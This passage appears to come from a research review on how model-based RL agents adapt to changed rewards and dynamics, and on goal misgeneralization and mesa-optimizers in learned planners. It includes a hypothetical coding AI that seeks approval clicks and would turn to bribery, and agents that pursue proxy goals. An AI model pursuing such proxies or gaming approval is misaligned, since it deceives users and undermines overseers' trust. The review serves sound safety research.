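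Suppose a mouse lives in a long corridor with four pieces of cheese at the left end and two at the right. It learns to go left from almost everywhere. We then put it behind a one-way door near the left end, where it repeatedly finds only one piece, before returning it to the middle. It has seen nothing new outside the left end, but if it can combine what it learned there with its knowledge of the corridor, it will immediately go right.

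The LoCA regret measures how much further training an agent needs before it does this. If half of its test runs still fail over a period of 1,000 training steps, that period adds 500 to the regret. An ideal planner scores zero. In a small grid, an agent that learned a one-step model and recalculated every value scored zero, even when it learned ten times more slowly. The test therefore measures how an agent uses new information rather than how fast it learns in general.

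van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method similar to Q-learning. With other settings, it was as high as 6,120. MuZero was better than the model-free agent, but it did not behave like an ideal planner on what is a simple problem. PlaNet, another planner with a learned model, could not learn the task in the first place.

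*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) tested PlaNet again, along with DreamerV2, on a two-jointed arm that could reach either of two targets. Neither adapted well when the reward changed at one of them. PlaNet searches for actions as it acts, while DreamerV2 trains a policy inside its model beforehand, so the failure was not specific to one way of using a model. Newer systems may adapt better.

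Wan and colleagues traced such failures to several causes, including planners' reliance on stored values. MuZero uses these values for anything beyond its search and updates them only along the paths it follows. The mouse behind the one-way door would correct its values only near the left end. A search from the middle of the corridor would not reach the corrected part, so the mouse would still rely on values that assumed four pieces of cheese.

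A model can also contain the old policy. Suppose the mouse's model predicts where it will be two steps after an action, assuming it then acts as usual. In the middle of the corridor, the mouse usually goes left. The model therefore predicts that a step to the right will be followed by a step back, so the mouse never finds a plan that leads to the right-hand end. When van Seijen and colleagues tested how well such models coped with a change in a grid, they measured a regret of 1,680 for a one-step model, 24,870 for a two-step model and 34,770 for a five-step model. On an ordinary task learned from scratch, the order was reversed, with the five-step model learning fastest.

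Neural networks add another problem, because both keeping and discarding old data can cause errors. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from a large store of past experience. If they keep the old data after a target's reward changes, they continue to learn its former reward, and DreamerV2's model did overestimate the new reward. When the researchers cleared the store at the change, the model learned the new reward correctly but showed catastrophic forgetting, losing the rewards everywhere else because training on one region altered its predictions for the others.

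A simpler agent from Wan and colleagues passed the test. It had a linear model in which learning about one place affected few others, and it updated the values of places it remembered as well as its current one. In Mountain Car, it reached nearly the best possible performance after experiencing the change only locally, but a version with neural networks did not. An agent can therefore use a model to adapt to a new reward, but having a model and a planner does not guarantee that it will.

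### Moving the goal or moving the barrier

Few experiments test the same agents on separate changes to the reward and the dynamics. Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Across Tasks Using Hybrid Model-Based Successor Feature Reinforcement Learning*, did so in a square room where an agent had to walk round a barrier to reach a goal.

The researchers compared four agents. The first stored long-run predictions as successor features. The second learned a one-step model but used it only to train long-run predictions. The third calculated values from a one-step model. The fourth, which the researchers designed, recalculated its successor features from a one-step model whenever the model changed, using the same matrix formula that turns the transition matrix P into a successor representation.

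On the first task, the agent with plain successor features learned fastest. It averaged 51 steps per attempt throughout training, compared with 92 for the agent that calculated values from its model. The researchers then swapped the start and the goal. All four agents learned this second task faster than the first.

When the researchers moved the barrier instead, the two agents that relied on trained long-run predictions kept heading for the new barrier and got stuck, as did the agent with a successor representation in the simulations by Russek and colleagues. The two agents that calculated from an up-to-date one-step model learned the changed task faster than the original one.

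The second agent is the most informative because it had a one-step model and still failed. Success depended on whether the agent recalculated from the model after the change. However, the evidence is limited to one room and one barrier. Malekzadeh and colleagues also gave some agents a better method of exploring than others, which may have affected how quickly the agents learned.

In that room, the agent had to discover the barrier by walking into it. In the mazes of Sobal and colleagues, agents could see the walls from above. Only the planner succeeded on new layouts, and training on five layouts was enough for it. When the researchers trained all six methods on a single fixed maze, every one reached 100%, so the other five failed on new layouts because the walls changed, not because the mazes were too hard for them.

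In the fixed two-room world, with plenty of good recordings, the planner reached 80% of its goals, while the five agents without a planner reached between 86% and 100%. The planner also took about 100 times as long to run. Planning was worthwhile there only when data were scarce or poor, or when the task changed.

One of these changes gave the agent a new kind of goal, which was to keep away from a pursuer instead of reaching a place. The researchers set the planner to maximise the distance to the pursuer's position instead of minimising it, and it needed no further training. They also adapted HILP, the best of the other agents in the two-room world, by reversing the direction in which it tried to move, but it was caught more often than the planner. The planner may have done well partly because it was given its new goal, whereas MuZero in Meta-World had to discover its own.

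The table lists the comparisons by what changed.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkeson and Santamaria | Goal for a pendulum | Model-based and model-free learning | Model-based learning needed less data and handled new goals efficiently |
| Anand and colleagues, Procgen | Layout, object positions and appearance together | Q-learning, Q-learning with a model, MuZero | 0.36, 0.45 and 0.50, rising to 0.64 with self-supervision |
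| Anand and colleagues, Meta-World | Task reward, with some new objects | Q-learning and MuZero, without practice | 6.8% and 26.5% on ML-10, 10.8% and 17.7% on ML-45 |
| Nam and colleagues | Goal, with familiar states and actions in new combinations | Planners with learned models, on old and new goals | With true positions, free movement held up and contact got worse |
| Walker and colleagues, *Crafter* | Task reward added after exploration, with new maps throughout | MuZero and Q-learning in each stage | Score of 16.4 for MuZero in both stages, 6.7 for Q-learning in both |
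| Walker and colleagues, RoboDesk | Task reward added, same desk | MuZero after either kind of exploration, or none | MuZero's exploration saved time but did not raise final success |
| Walker and colleagues, Meta-World | Task reward added, with new objects | MuZero and Q-learning, with and without exploration | Small early gain for MuZero, harm from Q-learning's exploration |
| van Seijen and colleagues | Reward in one place | MuZero and Sarsa | Regret of 2,240 and 7,300, against an ideal of 0 |
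| Wan and colleagues | Reward in one place | PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a linear model-based agent | Only the linear agent adapted, on a simpler task |
| Malekzadeh and colleagues, new goal | Start and goal swapped | Long-run predictions and one-step models | All four agents learned faster than before |
| Malekzadeh and colleagues, new barrier | Hidden dynamics | The same four agents | Only the two that recalculated from a one-step model adapted |
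| Sobal and colleagues, new goal | Avoiding a pursuer instead of reaching a place | A planner and HILP | The planner escaped more often |
| Sobal and colleagues, new mazes | Visible walls | A planner and five agents without one | Only the planner succeeded |

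## What goal a learned planner acquires

In the comparisons so far, designers built the planners and either gave them a goal or trained them to predict reward. A network that learns to plan without such help must also learn a goal. Training shapes this goal only indirectly, by reinforcing actions that earn reward, so the goal depends on what varied in training and what stayed the same.

### The argument from diverse tasks

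In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that diverse tasks favour networks that search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, such as actions or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. A learned planner that scores its plans against an explicit goal would be a mesa-optimizer. The Sokoban networks may not qualify, because researchers have not found a stored score for each plan in them.

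The argument concerns where the work of finding good actions takes place. Training can tune a separate response for each task, or it can produce a search procedure that finds a response when the task arrives. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidate policies. Suppose training can do P bits of work, and each of N tasks needs a completely different policy. If it costs f(x) bits to produce a search that does x bits of work on every task, then each task receives

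(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is the tuning, which the tasks share, and the second is the search, which every task gets in full. For example, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With two tasks, the best x is 1, so the search supplies 1 of the 50.5 bits that each task receives. With ten tasks, the best x is 5, and the search supplies 5 of 12.5 bits. With 20 tasks, the best x is 10, which uses all of P for the search and gives each task 10 bits, twice as many as tuning alone would.

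This model does not distinguish between kinds of diversity. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because environments can differ in their details, their broad type or both. A hundred colour schemes would count as one task, and a hundred food locations in one maze as fewer than a hundred, because many routes overlap. The model's prediction is also the same for a hundred mazes with one goal as for a hundred goals in one maze, although the two could produce very different mesa-objectives.

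Learning to plan may not require variation in training. Training that strongly favours short descriptions could produce a general search procedure even in a single long maze, because the procedure could be shorter than a list of every turn. A penalty on computing time would instead favour stored responses.

A learned planner's mesa-objective can differ from the training objective because training selects a network by its outputs. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things earns the same reward there as one that seeks doors, and their behavior would differ only in mazes with blue doors or other red objects. Seeking red things is then a proxy, a substitute goal that coincides with the true goal in training. A proxy can also save computation, since the agent does not have to work out each time what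 will lead to the true goal.

### One goal in many layouts

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents do learn such proxies. Goal misgeneralization means that an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers trained agents on many different levels of modified Procgen games in which some feature always accompanied the reward, then separated that feature from the reward.

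| Game | What stayed the same in training | Change in the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, with obstacles and enemies | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and went to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Goal both yellow and line-shaped | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
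| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In CoinRun, agents trained on varied layouts learned to get past obstacles, but their goal remained ambiguous. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so more levels of that kind would not have separated the two goals. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made agents go for it much more reliably, and doing so in a larger share of levels helped more.

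A little variation in the goal's position did not always stop agents from relying on location. In the cheese maze, the researchers also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The 2% result is also not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar games and varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. Agents trained on a fixed mix of levels pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

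Rare levels may have little effect on which goal the agent learns. If no level is worth more than 1, a policy that fails completely in 1% of levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent that always follows the proxy.

Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method selects more of those levels. They proved that an agent that nearly minimises its worst-case regret must also do nearly as well as possible on any new mix of the same levels. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods they tried worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also made edited copies of levels and used the best possible score for each. It worked in all three games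 even when only 0.001% of the original levels were distinguishing.

The best possible score is usually unknown. When the same method had to estimate that score from past attempts, it did worse in the keys game than training on a fixed mix. The remedy also requires a way to find or create distinguishing levels, and a reward that is correct in them.

Changes of appearance can also separate goals. In the example with red doors, a planner that seeks red things would no longer earn full reward if the doors were painted different colours.

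Without such variation, an arbitrary detail may determine which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of the maze with the line. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of the images these agents receive. When they had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line, some preferred the gem and others the line, although only the random seed differed between their training runs. The colour channel each agent had learned to use partly explained its choice. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely a result of how computers encode images.

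### Goals the agent must infer

Varying the goal itself seems a more direct way to keep an agent from learning a fixed proxy. If nothing signals the current goal, an agent without memory can only learn a compromise, as the averaging result showed. An agent with memory can work out the goal from its rewards, but it will learn to do this only if there is no easier clue in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed at random in every episode. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it received its past reward as an input. In some training episodes, a partner that knew the order visited the spheres too. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

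The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did much worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could have told from its own penalties that something was wrong. The correct order had varied in training, but following the partner had always earned reward. Training with both reliable and unreliable partners might have taught the agent to check its reward. The agent's developers had suggested using a wider range of partners to solve the problem.

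A goal can also change between stages of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in changing mazes, then retrained copies of them on a second object. They tested 108 agents on pairs drawn from 24 objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for 90% of the others, which object an agent would choose more often.

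Features of the first goal kept some of their value after retraining. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of a goal's features only until the whole object is valuable enough. In a simplified version, suppose an object must be worth 4. Training on a red cross makes red and cross worth 2 each. If the next goal is a black ring, black and ring also rise to 2 while red and cross stay at 2, so the agent values its old goal as much as its new one. If the next goal is instead a red ring, red already supplies 2 of the 4, so red rises to 3 and ring only to 1. Brown and Young saw both effects in their agents, which kept valuing old features and learned less about a new feature when it was paired with an old one.

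These results come from one type of network and one training run per agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that results depended heavily on the random seed, so the patterns across many agents are more reliable than any single agent's preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour here, but the original maze result was the reverse, so neither seems to be a general rule.

### Goals the agent is told

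Stating a goal removes the ambiguity only if the agent has to use the statement. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LangForce* by training a robot policy on images without the written instructions. In three sets of tasks where each scene had only one task, it succeeded 86 to 99.6% of the time, compared with 92 to 98.8% for a policy that also received instructions. In a fourth set, where the same arrangement of objects could call for several different tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the policy with instructions.

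The researchers express this as a limit on information:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the robot's action a reveals about the instruction ℓ to someone who already sees the scene v. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the scene. If each scene has one task, the right side is zero, so training gives the robot no reason to use the instruction. With eight equally likely tasks per scene, the right side is 3 bits. Training should therefore vary the instruction while the scene stays the same, which is goal variation in the strict sense. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that a robot model trained with a visual cue that always matched the instruction followed the cue when the two later conflicted.

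An agent can also misuse the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six robot models by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. Three models still reached for the location they had learned for the scene's original task. The other three usually reached for the place where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. These three had learned to use the instruction mostly as a cue for a stored location. To prevent this, training would also have to move the objects.

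An agent that carries out every instruction correctly may be doing so in pursuit of another goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes software on request and learns to seek clicks on the "merge" button, which people click to accept its code. The requests vary, but good code is always the best way to get a click, so the system appears to share each user's goal. If it later found that it could get more clicks by bribery, it would no longer have a reason to write good code. More varied requests would not separate the two goals. Training would need cases where people accept bad code or reject good code, and a reward that still depended on the code's quality. This hypothetical problem has the same structure as the one in CoinRun, where new layouts could not separate the coin from the end of the level.

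### A wrong goal or a misdirected habit

The agents in these experiments may not have been planning, so none of the experiments shows that a learned planner acquired the wrong goal. A CoinRun agent, for example, could have learned to run right and jump over whatever was in its way. Langosco and colleagues write that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require search or an internal goal.

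In one of the CoinRun tests, the agent's behavior fits a habit better than a plan based on its own value estimates. The agent had a policy that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, so a planner guided by the critic would have stopped there. When the researchers let the agent pass through this wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. The policy could still have been pursuing another internal goal, such as getting as far right as possible.

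Competent behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is planning. Langosco and colleagues used a statistical test that compares how well a path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits an arbitrary fixed policy. The test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed. But the mouse with 72 stored moves would also take efficient routes to the wrong square, without planning, if it looked up the wrong food location. Hubinger and colleagues point out that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure.

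*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels in a network that seemed to track the cheese, the agent's goal. Changing the activity in these channels could steer the agent towards chosen squares. On a measure of how likely the agent was to follow the route to the chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of locating it. The edits show that a representation of the goal's position affected the agent's moves, but not that the agent worked out a route, because a stored rule could use the same representation.

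Zhang and colleagues identified a stored response more directly in π0.5, one of their six robot models. They moved the requested object and blocked each of two internal pathways in turn. With neither pathway blocked, the robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. It never did so when they blocked the pathway that uses the instruction to find the object in the image, but it succeeded 64 times when they blocked the direct pathway from instruction to action. The direct pathway had been pulling the arm towards the object's old position. Blocking it made almost no difference when the object had not been moved, so ordinary tests would not have revealed its effect.

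To show that a planner has the wrong goal, researchers would need to find both its plan and the goal that selects that plan. They could train an agent on new mazes with the cheese always in the corner, then move the cheese and try to decode the planned route from the agent's network before it sets out. If the agent is planning to reach the corner, blocking that route with a wall should make it plan another route there. Editing its internal goal to a different square should change the whole planned route, including later steps, and the agent should then follow the new route. If the edit changed only the next move, or the agent kept trying its old moves at the new wall, habit would be the better explanation.

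Whether an agent follows a habit or plans towards a goal affects how it would behave as it became more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner's estimate of reward is biased, a more accurate model of the dynamics can make goal misgeneralization worse. If a new wall blocked the way to the corner, a mouse with a habit of running there might stop at the wall, while a mouse that planned to reach the corner would find a way round.
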